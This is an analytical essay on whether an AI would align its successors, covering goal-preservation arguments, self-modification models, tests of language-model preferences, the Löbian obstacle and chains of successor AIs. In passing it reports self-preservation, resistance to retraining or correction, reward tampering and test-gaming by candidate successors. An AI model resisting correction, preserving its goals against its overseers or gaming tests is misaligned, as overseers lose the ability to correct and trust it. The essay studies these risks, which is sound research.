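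Some AIs could still be closer to parents than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. He was arguing about an AI with unspecified code, and a language model trained on human writing is a much less arbitrary kind of mind. Its training data includes what parents say about hoping for children, worrying about them and forgiving them, and it could have learned some of their attitude from this. If its successor learns from the same writing, the two might also share something like the common ground between the conservative father and his socialist son.

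It isn't clear how deep such an attitude would go. A model that predicts text well can describe a mother's love even if its own choices show nothing similar. In Hao and Ho's experiment, language models nearly always preferred a successor that shared their preferences, which doesn't seem especially permissive. But many human parents would probably give the same answer if asked before the birth, and still love a child who turned out very different. To find out whether an AI was like them, researchers would need to see how it treated a successor that had already turned out differently.

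Sharing a design could also help. A successor that begins as a copy of its maker inherits far more of what shaped its maker than a child does, since a child gets only half of each parent's genes. Some evidence also suggests that related models can pass on traits through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. An AI that wanted to take no more risk than a parent does would therefore have reason to build a slightly better copy of itself, and to do so while others could still stop the copy if it went wrong.

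## Whether capable agents try to keep their goals

The paper clip AI has a reason to fear a steel-collecting successor only if it cares how many paper clips there will be once the successor takes over. Gans and Salib assume that it does, as do most of their critics. This assumption rests on an argument that capable agents will protect their current goals. The argument is good, but it works only for agents that evaluate their own future in a particular way.

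### Judging a change by present goals

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all capable systems would protect their *utility functions* from modification. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the agent tries to bring about outcomes with high scores. Suppose the paper clip AI has a button that would make it want steel instead. The argument then runs:

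1. The AI does whatever it expects to lead to the most paper clips.
2. If it presses the button, its future self will collect steel.
3. A future in which it collects steel contains fewer paper clips.
4. So it leaves the button alone.

An AI deciding whether to let itself be changed to want steel wouldn't count how delighted its future self would be with the steel, because it doesn't want steel when it decides. Omohundro makes the same point about a chess-playing robot. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

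In the *Preference stability* version of Yudkowsky's well-known example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he now thinks would be bad. The example also illustrates that being able to change one's values doesn't supply a motive for doing so, contrary to the assumption that an AI able to edit its own code would discard whatever values its makers gave it.

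*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses Totschnig's work on whether an AI's goals are final, states two conditions for the argument. The agent must aim only to maximize its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function. The first condition is a strong assumption about what an AI is like, and the second is close to what Salib calls recognizing the risk.

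*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the claim that capable agents will try to keep their goals. Scenarios based on that claim tend to picture an agent optimizing for one overriding goal, whereas the paper describes an agent with many values, which steer it towards steps that seemed to work in the past. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. If an AI values both paper clips and its owner's trust, and the owner asks it to care a little less about paper clips, refusing protects the paper clip goal but damages the owner's trust.

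Still, the argument doesn't require an agent obsessed with a single goal. Gallow, who was skeptical that most possible goals favor seeking intelligence, found that even randomly chosen desires favor keeping the desires one has. A toy example, much simpler than his model, shows why. Suppose his agent Sia will later choose between two outcomes, and her present desires give each a random score between 0 and 1. If she keeps those desires, she will pick the outcome with the higher score, which averages 2/3. If she swaps them for unrelated desires, her choice will be random by her present standards, and its score will average 1/2.

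We can put a successor in place of Sia's future self. Suppose a smarter system would find ten possible outcomes where Sia would find only two. If it shares her desires, it will pick the best of the ten, which averages 10/11, or about 0.91. If its desires are unrelated to hers, she gets 0.5 on average, and if she builds nothing she gets 0.67. The break-even probability is (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.91 − 0.5), or about 0.41. So Sia has a reason to care about alignment although we have assumed nothing about what she wants. (A successor that competed with her for the same metal would leave her with less than 0.5, and the threshold would be higher.)

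### Three ways to evaluate the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an action in the world, and it can also choose a new utility function or a new *policy*, the rule by which it picks its actions. To evaluate a plan, it adds up the utility it expects at every step, counting later steps for less. The agents differ in which utility function they use for this sum and in how they expect to act later:

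- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly expects that a changed version of itself will behave differently.

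Their example is an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the AI wins half its games, scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and counts each game 10% less than the one before. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so continuing to play is worth 5. After the command, every game would score 1 under the new function, but the AI would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would never win again.

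| Kind of agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result behind each row. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to make itself satisfied with everything. It may then care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone switches it off. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so it may wreck itself by accident.

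A realistic agent may still modify itself, for instance to run faster. But every version it chooses to become will still act as well as possible by the original utility function. Even so, it may not do what its designers hoped. The chess AI wouldn't rewrite its own goal, but the proof doesn't rule out that it would tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

Everitt and colleagues concede that part of this result is "nearly tautological", since an agent that judges futures by its present goals will choose futures that suit those goals. The rest of their paper is more informative because it shows that an agent can be an excellent planner and still have no interest in keeping its goals. They warn that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty kinds of agent, and that reinforcement learning can produce the hedonistic kind.

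If an AI treats its successor as its own later self, the three kinds of AI would decide very differently whether to build one. A hedonistic AI would be pleased with any successor that was easy to satisfy, and might think a steel collector ideal in a world full of steel. An ignorant AI would expect the successor to continue the AI's work, and would build it without hesitation. Only a realistic AI would have the worry that Gans and Salib describe.

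Even a realistic AI could end up with a steel collector as its successor. In the model, an agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. The proof therefore rules out choosing a bad successor on purpose, but it doesn't cover an AI whose successor learns the wrong goal despite being trained on the right reward, as happened with the agent that collected keys.

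### When giving up a goal serves it

Sometimes an agent can serve its present goals best by changing them. Omohundro allowed for this from the beginning, giving the examples of a system so poor that it accepts payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that would rather accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones than be destroyed. Suppose the paper clip AI's owners will switch it off tomorrow unless it agrees to care equally about paper clips and advertising. It agrees, because it will then make half a million more paper clips, and it would make none if it were switched off.

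*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a more dramatic case, in which a stronger AI kidnaps a paper clip maximizer and orders it to care about preserving ecosystems instead. If obeying is the only way to get more paper clips made, the maximizer should obey and actually adopt the new goal.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception:

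- Other agents may be able to see an agent's goals and treat it accordingly. An agent that nobody trusts could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it has done so.
- Others may simply prefer the agent to have different goals, and the agent may have a reason to please them, or to annoy them.
- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent.
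- Part of a complicated utility function may cost more to store and process than it is worth, if it hardly ever affects a decision. The agent may then delete it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also gives the first of these exceptions, with the example of an agent that makes itself always honor contracts so that others will deal with it. This exception could easily matter to an AI that needs other people's permission, or their computers, to build a successor. They might agree only if the successor would look after their interests too. The AI would then deliberately build a successor whose goals differed from its own, because otherwise it couldn't build one at all.

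The last exception is more worrying over a chain of successors. Each AI might reasonably delete a part of its goal that it almost never used. But a successor that runs a thousand factories will face situations its maker never did, and the deleted part may have covered them.

The forum user erratio asks what could persuade Gandhi to take the pill. Suppose he is the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete an AI that would be disastrous for everyone. He should take the pill if he wants there to be as few killings as possible and is sure of his facts, but refuse it if he wants never to be a killer himself. An AI could have either type of goal. One that wanted paper clips to exist would hand over to a successor that made more of them, while one that wanted to make paper clips itself would have much less use for a successor, even a loyal one.

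In all these cases, the agent still judges the change by the goals it already has. The exceptions limit when we can conclude that agents will keep their goals, but they don't refute the reasoning behind that conclusion.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the argument that AIs will protect their goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument is supposed to apply whatever an AI's ends are, so it appeals only to means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler claim that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

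In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She had no cake to turn down on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so according to the paper she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

Most people who replied to Southan in an online discussion of the paper thought this was the wrong place to look for the mistake. One critic considered Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She doesn't press it, so the wall never gets finished. The critic argued that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that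 will prevent it.

The paper anticipates this reply and calls it the "delay objection". It accepts that depriving oneself of a means one will need later is normally irrational. It makes an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone, and by then it isn't the agent's failure. The critic answers that neglecting a necessary means makes someone means-irrational whether or not they actually fail.

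In the discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. He denies only that giving it up is irrational, and he isn't predicting what any AI will do. His critics sometimes thought he was claiming more than this.

Other critics suspected that the argument works only for very shortsighted agents. Suppose the paper clip AI can choose between two actions that each produce 10 paper clips today, but one also makes it want cakes instead of paper clips from tomorrow on. If the AI counts only today's paper clips, the actions are equally good. If it also counts tomorrow's, keeping its goal leads to 20 paper clips and changing it leads to 10, so it keeps its goal. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on shortsightedness, and that the real disagreement is about what it is to have a goal.

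He seems to be right about where the disagreement lies. If the AI wants the world to contain a lot of paper clips, a future without them is bad by its present goal, even if it will no longer care by then. If it only wants to avoid failing at whatever goal it has at the time, dropping a goal is as good as achieving it. One commenter wrote the first case as a sum in which the agent scores every future state by its starting values. The commenter argued that people are likely to build AIs of this kind because people are roughly like that, current AIs seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't.

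Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it needs more assumptions than Omohundro or Bostrom would want, since they meant their argument to apply even to a superintelligence that was nothing like people or present AIs. The criticism is fair, because rationality alone doesn't make an agent keep its goals. To argue that an AI will keep them, one must also assume that its goals are about how the world turns out, including after the AI itself has changed.

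The timing problem is a weaker objection to the case for holding back than it might seem. At most, it shows that an AI may rationally turn *itself* into a steel collector. An AI that builds a separate steel collector will still want paper clips when the metal runs out, so it will fail at a goal it still has. It can dislike that prospect without having a special reason to preserve its goals.

### Changes that people choose

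People often do things that they know may change their values, such as moving abroad, going to university or having children. If they all protected their values as Gandhi does in the pill example, they would be much more careful about these choices.

Bostrom discusses someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, predicting that she will come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that she may value certain experiences, or being a parent, as ends in themselves, and that the change in her goals comes with these. This explanation fits the standard argument.

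University is a harder case, because a new student can't say which of her beliefs will change or how. She may still expect to approve of the changes, because they will come from learning more, which she already considers a good way to change her mind. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do and hates it. Most pacifists would also refuse to attend a university if they knew it would turn them into murderers.

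An AI might treat its successors the same way. It could be content for a successor to change its goals for reasons the AI itself would accept, such as new evidence, and would hardly consider that successor misaligned. It could still object to changes caused by a quirk of training. But the AI would have to judge which kind of change had occurred, often before it understood the successor's reasons.

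People may also be unsure what they want, and some apparent changes of goal may be discoveries about what they already wanted. Designers could make an AI that was similarly unsure. Suppose its final goal is to do what its owner wants, and it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants bent paper clips and a 40% chance that she wants cast ones. If the right kind is worth 100 and the wrong kind nothing, bending clips without asking is worth 60 on average, while asking first is worth 100. The AI would welcome correction because it would learn how to achieve its goal, and the goal itself would stay the same.

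The agent's interest in correction would fade as it became more confident. At 99% confidence, asking would gain it only 1 point, so it wouldn't ask if doing so lost it 2 points. It would reason the same way even if its confidence were mistaken.

Whether an AI tries to keep its goals depends partly on its design. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if learning changes an AI's utility function, rather than its beliefs about a fixed one, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It would judge any values it learned later by its present function, and so regard them as mistakes. It would also resist designers who wanted to replace its function after realizing they had given it the wrong one.

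An AI that was unsure of its values in the first sense could be unusually willing to build a successor. The successor wouldn't need to agree with it about bent paper clips, since a smarter system that disagreed might well be right about what the owner wanted. But the successor would need to care about what the owner wanted, so the AI would face the same alignment problem for that goal.

### What language models seem to prefer

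None of this shows what existing AIs are like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by asking 18 openly available language models and five proprietary ones to choose between pairs of outcomes. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions to allow for inconsistent answers.

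They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility with some random variation around it, so a model will usually choose the outcome with the higher average. For example, if one outcome's average is higher by 1 and the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose that outcome about 84% of the time.

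The choices of more capable models fitted a utility function more closely. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

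The researchers tested how models regarded changes to their values by taking pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, describing a future in which it would rank them the other way round, and measuring how much the model liked that future. More capable models had a stronger tendency to dislike larger reversals. A preliminary test, more directly relevant to successors, included outcomes in which the AI was replicated with varying degrees of similarity to itself. The researchers scored each outcome by multiplying the similarity by how much the outcome helped the AI to reproduce. These scores were moderately correlated with the models' preferences, and for some models the correlation was over 50%.

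Mazeika and colleagues say that these results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values. The models only answered questions about imaginary futures. The researchers also retrained a model so that its preferences matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the new preferences carried over to unfamiliar scenarios.

Models may also dislike large reversals of their preferences for reasons other than attachment to their own values. Suppose a model ranks saving a town from a flood far above receiving a parrot. A future in which an AI would rather have the parrot sounds bad, whichever AI it is. A larger model may rate this future low simply because it recognizes bad outcomes better than a smaller model does. Researchers could test this by describing the same reversal in another AI and seeing whether the model dislikes it just as much.

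Critics of this kind of measurement also object that a model's answers can change with the format of the questions, for instance when researchers allow it to say that it has no preference. A test that accepts only "A" or "B" will rank outcomes even if the model doesn't distinguish between them in any other setting. Averaging over the order of the options removes one source of error, but it can't show that the same ranking would guide what the model does in real work. The models tested are also old. GPT-4o, which features heavily in the results, is far less capable than current systems.

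Even if the measurements are sound, an agent can have coherent preferences without wanting to keep them. Everitt's hedonistic agent could have a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes today and replace it tomorrow. To tell whether a model resembles that agent or one that would keep its preferences, we would need to know how it evaluates a future in which its preferences have changed. Of these tests, only the reversal test is meant to measure that.

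Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which value falls steeply over a short delay and then more gently. People tend to discount the future this way too, which makes them disagree with their later selves.

Suppose an AI values a sum of money by dividing it by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it has to wait. It then prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, because the later sum is worth only about $917 to it. But it prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12 months, because these are worth about $306 and $294 to it now. After the 12 months have passed, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. If it judges by its present preferences, it has a reason to stop its later self from doing so, perhaps by rewriting the rule it uses to discount the future.

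To protect its current goals, this AI would have to change itself, and a successor that discounted the future differently might serve those goals better than an exact copy would. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before.

In Hao and Ho's 2026 experiment, models nearly always chose a successor that shared their preferences. This result suggests the same conclusion as the reversal test and has similar limits. Some models have gone further and acted to stop retraining from changing their values, but in a 2025 comparison only a few of the models tested did this.

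## Whether an AI could align a successor more easily than humans can

An AI that wants to keep its goals still has to find a way to improve without changing them. It has some options that people lack, such as doubling the speed at which it runs or making a thousand copies of itself to get more work done.

### Safer and riskier ways to improve

The term "self-improvement" now covers many activities. According to the survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops*, language models routinely revise their own answers, train on data they generated and rewrite their "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to its tools. The survey cites an essay in which the AI company Anthropic orders such activities by how much the AI does without people. An AI worried about its goals might prefer to order them by how much of its present mind would survive the change, roughly like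 this:

| Improvement | What stays the same | How the builder's goals could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | The whole mind | A much faster mind may come to want different things |
| Exact copies | Each copy's mind | Copies may compete, or act badly as a group |
| Small edits | Nearly all of the mind | Many small changes may add up |
| Further training | The design and the starting weights | New skills may bring new goals |
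| A new design | Perhaps nothing | The successor learns its goals from the beginning |

Salib illustrates his worry about much faster hardware with a simulated human brain running at enormous speed. The simulated person would solve problems differently and find the ordinary world too slow to deal with. At 1,000 times normal speed, she would wait nearly three years of her own time for a parcel due tomorrow. At the same speed, a paper clip AI would wait over half an hour for a machine to finish a two-second bend, and might turn to work that involved less waiting. This would change how the AI spent its time, but it is less clear that it would change its final goal.

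When Salib presented his argument on a forum, one critic said that if he were a digital copy of a human brain, he would accept faster processors and more memory. The critic would hesitate to change the core of his thinking, but he could become much more capable by attaching a calculator or a search engine to it, and might then be clever enough to prove that deeper changes were safe. Salib agreed that a bit more speed would probably do no harm. He suggested reserving the term "self-improvement" for changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways, which makes his claim narrower but easier to defend.

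Salib points out that exact copies of an AI can be rivals even though they start with the same goals, because a goal can refer to the AI that has it. For example, if each copy wants to maximize the metal that *it* bends, the copies are rivals. Salib thinks such goals are likely because he expects most AIs to be scored only on their own results.

This seems too confident. In a factory with only one AI, "metal that I bend" and "metal that gets bent" always refer to the same metal, so the training doesn't determine which goal the AI learns. The CoinRun agents' training was ambiguous in the same way because the coin was always on the right.

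Salib also notes that corporations and governments often act in ways that don't match their members' goals. Similarly, if a thousand copies of an AI each sensibly tried to buy steel, they could drive up its price for all of them. One critic proposed that the AI forbid its copies to copy themselves, and delete them after a short time or once they finished a task. This would limit drift, but it works best for an AI that cares how many paper clips the world contains. A copy that wants to be the one bending metal has as much reason to avoid deletion as the original.

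Other critics suggested making many small edits, checking each one and keeping backups. Salib answered that an edited AI whose goals had changed wouldn't want to restore the backup, because it would be protecting its new goals. This objection is good if an AI edits itself and then judges the result, but weaker if the AI edits only a copy and keeps control of the power switch.

Further training is riskier, because the trainer chooses the training material but not the resulting weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training a language model on a narrow task left it broadly misaligned. So an AI that retrained itself only to get better at bookkeeping might also change in unrelated ways.

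A builder usually has the least to rely on when the design is completely new. An exception might be a design so transparent that the builder could write its goal into it explicitly. One participant in the forum discussion doubted this would be an improvement, because systems that learn nearly everything from data seem to do most tasks better than systems whose makers specify the parts.

The safer improvements could still achieve a great deal. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a scenario with 10,000 simulated researchers working at 10 times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, but each would have only two and a half years to think, which could limit progress if some discoveries depend on earlier ones. An AI could therefore copy itself and speed itself up, then use the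 extra labor to work out how to make the riskier changes safely.

### Why the AI can't simply prove that its successor is safe

Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. For the same reason, an AI that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. The researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the *Vingean principle* in a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of such agents.)

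The builder therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a trip to an unfamiliar city, where you choose the route in advance but trust your future self to work out each step. *Vingean reflection* is this kind of reasoning about a future self or successor that may be much more intelligent.

The usual theory of rational choice fits this problem poorly because it assumes an agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knew its successor would act rationally would also know exactly what the successor would do. Some theorists have therefore studied agents that rely on formal proofs. Such an agent can prove that every action a successor might take has some property without listing the actions.

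In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for a builder that acts only on proof:

1. The builder takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal.
2. It considers switching on a successor that has the same goal, follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof.
3. The builder knows that the successor will do only what it has proved will achieve the goal.
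4. To conclude that the successor will in fact achieve it, the builder must assume that whatever this system proves is true.
5. But the builder uses this system too, and no such system can consistently make that assumption about itself.

The last step comes from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P, where □P means that P is provable. A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless.

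A builder can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. In a series of systems where each adds the assumption that the one below it is sound, an AI using system 10 could approve a successor that used system 9, which could approve one that used system 8. The tenth successor would use system 0 and couldn't approve a successor of its own. This limit, called the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even though every successor in the example has exactly the right goal.

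Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they described two endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of proving power. But Demski and Garrabrant say the results up to 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold.

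They add that trusting one's future self without a reason leads to a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the paper clip AI has to repair its furnace at some point. If it reasons every morning that it can skip the repair that day because its future self will certainly do it, it never repairs the furnace.

### How much the obstacle matters

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests letting the successor think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. A comment on Demski's forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests that the obstacle matters less if one level of the learning system stays fixed while the rest becomes very powerful. These restrictions make a successor easier to trust, but the builder loses some of what it wanted from one.

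*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the agent instead. Its agents have true knowledge and good evidence for their beliefs, but they don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem isn't derivable in the logic that describes them, so these more modest agents can avoid the contradiction, though they still need some evidence that their successors deserve trust.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubts that proofs would help much. A proof about the outside world depends on the probabilities the agent assumed at the start. Since those are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares also think it unlikely that real agents would base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider them the best available formal model of reasoning about a smarter agent.

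The obstacle therefore mainly affects an AI that demands a guarantee, like the AI in the forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*. An AI that followed the break-even rule wouldn't need one, just as people don't need to prove that arithmetic is consistent before crossing a bridge.

Some researchers reply that ordinary confidence in each change is not enough when an AI makes a very long series of them. If an AI makes a billion changes to itself and wants a 90% chance that none of them spoils its goals, the chance of failure at each change must be about one in 10 billion. It is hard to see how experience or careful thought alone could justify that much confidence. But an AI that made ten large changes would need only about 99% confidence in each.

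Proofs could still help with part of the job. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring programs that can change themselves to supply a proof with each change. She thinks recent progress in software verification and language models may make this more practical. A builder could use such proofs to ensure that its successor never opened certain files. But to prove that the successor wanted paper clips, the builder would first need a precise statement of what wanting paper clips means for a network with billions of weights.

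Demski and Garrabrant think this lack of a definition is the deeper problem. A builder that can't write down exactly what it wants can't guarantee that a successor will want the same thing. The builder also can't specify the right behavior case by case, because it wants the successor to handle situations that the builder can't understand.

The successor has a difficult job too, even if it is willing. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler is confused about the world, and the right questions can make it appear to want almost anything. A successor would have similar trouble if the paper clip AI had never considered whether a plastic clip counts as a paper clip.

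An AI's safeguards may be harder to pass on to a successor than its goals. One proposal for a safer AI is a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from, say, the top 1% of a set of mostly trustworthy actions instead of always taking the action that looks best. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer. So people could make a cautious AI that builds an incautious successor, even if neither AI had rejected caution as a goal.

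### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent can safely modify itself, assuming that it always makes the best available choice. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the model but allowed the agent to be slightly imperfect, and asked how much value, measured by its original goals, it could be losing after t steps.

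In their model, an agent gains between 0 and 1 at each step. Let each step count for 10% less than the one before, so that the most it can hope for is 10. Let its choices fall short of the best by at most 0.01. If it can't modify itself, this is a trivial fault. If it can, the worst-case loss at step t is

0.01 / 0.9^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 10.

That is about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67.

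The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1 that is 44 steps away counts for slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent that makes errors of up to 0.01 may accept a change to itself that will cause that loss. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. If each step counts for only 1% less than the one before, the same fault takes more than 900 steps to destroy everything.

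Tětek and colleagues found that other faults don't grow in this way. If an agent is slightly wrong about what people value, how its environment works or how much to discount the future, but chooses perfectly given those errors, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase the worst-case loss. It never accepts a change that looks worse to it, so it stays about as wrong as it was at the start. For example, if its idea of what people value is off by up to 0.01 at every step, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.2, however long it runs.

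These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do so badly. They also assume that people can't correct the agent, and that it can make any change to itself with perfect control. An AI that trains a successor has much less control, so the reassuring result about mistaken beliefs doesn't extend to mistakes about the goals the successor has learned.

### The builder's advantages

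Aligning a system with 100 requirements is probably not much easier than aligning it with 1,000, according to one reply to the critics who expected simple goals to be easier to pass on. The reply held that the greater difficulty is getting a more capable system to pursue its maker's requirements at all. A trained AI may not have a simple goal anyway. The person who wrote its reward formula might call it a paper clip maximizer, while the AI cared about bending, a certain shade of steel and praise from the factory's owner.

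An AI might also have complete access to its own weights, while no person has that kind of access to her own neurons. But a person wouldn't learn what she wants most by studying a perfect scan of her brain, and Salib's metal-bending AI has the same difficulty. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful, suggesting that an AI may interpret another AI's mind more easily than a human could because the two AIs might "think" in the same language. This is most plausible when the successor began as a copy of the builder, since two systems with different designs might have no more language in common than an AI and a person do.

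The ability to experiment seems to me a bigger advantage. A builder could put itself and a trial successor through the same million situations and compare their choices, without first having to describe its goals. Human developers can also test an AI in a million situations, but they can't make a million choices themselves to compare with the AI's. One of Salib's critics said that in the AI's position he would experiment on copies of himself and release an improved copy only when the risk of an unnoticed fault in it was smaller than the risk that somebody would destroy him.

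Such a comparison can reveal only the differences that show up in the situations it includes. An AI that values bending and a successor that values casting will behave the same way in a factory with no casting machine. The builder may also never think of the situations in which a smarter successor would behave differently.

If the builder tests many candidates and keeps the one that scores best, that score will also be misleadingly high. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height, which is imperfectly related to ability. The tallest players will usually be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Suppose the paper clip AI trains 1,000 successors whose true loyalty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its test adds random errors with the same standard deviation. The best scorer will score about 4.6 above average, but its true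 loyalty will be only about 2.3 above average, because half of its lead comes from test error.

The AI could allow for luck by halving the top candidate's lead on the test. It would have more trouble with a disloyal candidate that recognized the test and gave the answers its maker wanted. The more candidates it tried, the more likely it would be to come across one like that and choose it.

### Small steps between generations

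A builder could also avoid having to align a successor far smarter than itself by increasing capability in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that people do this, starting with an AI they could trust with research projects lasting about a year. That AI would build a slightly more capable one, which would build another, and so on. As the AIs became harder to check, the AIs checking them would become more capable too.

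The post suggests two ways that agents able to handle 12-month projects might train one to handle 24-month projects. Several of them could grade the new agent together, or they could ask it questions whose answers they know but keep hidden, such as what happened after some past date. These methods would work well for competence, but the builder would learn less from them about the new agent's goals, since an agent can correctly predict last year's steel prices whatever its goals are.

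Ten doublings like this would take an AI from one-year projects to thousand-year ones. In a comment on the post, one critic asked what would happen if alignment had a 98% chance of surviving each step. If the steps are independent and lost goals never return, we just multiply:

| Chance that the goals survive each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
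| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Small steps aren't automatically safer than a large one. Suppose one big leap to the same level of capability has a 60% chance of keeping the builder's goals. Dividing it into ten steps is safer only if each step has a better than 95% chance. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, each small step has a 4% chance of failing instead of 40%, and all ten succeed about 66% of the time, which is only slightly better. If the risk falls with the square of the size, each has only a 0.4% chance of failing, and all ten succeed 96% of the time. Small steps are therefore much safer only if the risk shrinks much faster than the step size.

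Errors would not compound as they do in the table in several situations. One is when the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the builder's alignment method is sound and always works, and a 5% chance that it has a flaw that makes it fail at the first step. Then the chance that the goals survive is 95% whether there is one step or fifty.

Later generations could also repair mistakes. If each step has a 5% chance of spoiling the goals, but spoiled goals have a 50% chance of being repaired at the next step, the chance of having the right goals settles at about 91%. A misaligned successor wouldn't want its goals repaired, though, so repair depends on an earlier version, or someone else who shares that version's goals, staying in control.

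Each generation might also be better at alignment than the one before. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves at every step, about 90% of chains keep the original goals, no matter how long the chain is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a similar hope, that there is a "basin" in which AIs that follow instructions fairly well can build AIs that follow them better.

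The critic who suggested the 98% figure expected the opposite, because systems at different levels of ability have different problems. Stopping one system from making up facts does little to stop the next from flattering users. The critic compared alignment to computer security, where engineers keep fixing vulnerabilities but the number left never approaches zero, since every new feature brings more. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and doubles at each step, only about 18% of chains still have the original goals after seven steps. Nobody has measured these rates, and the small-steps argument depends on them much more than on any general principle.

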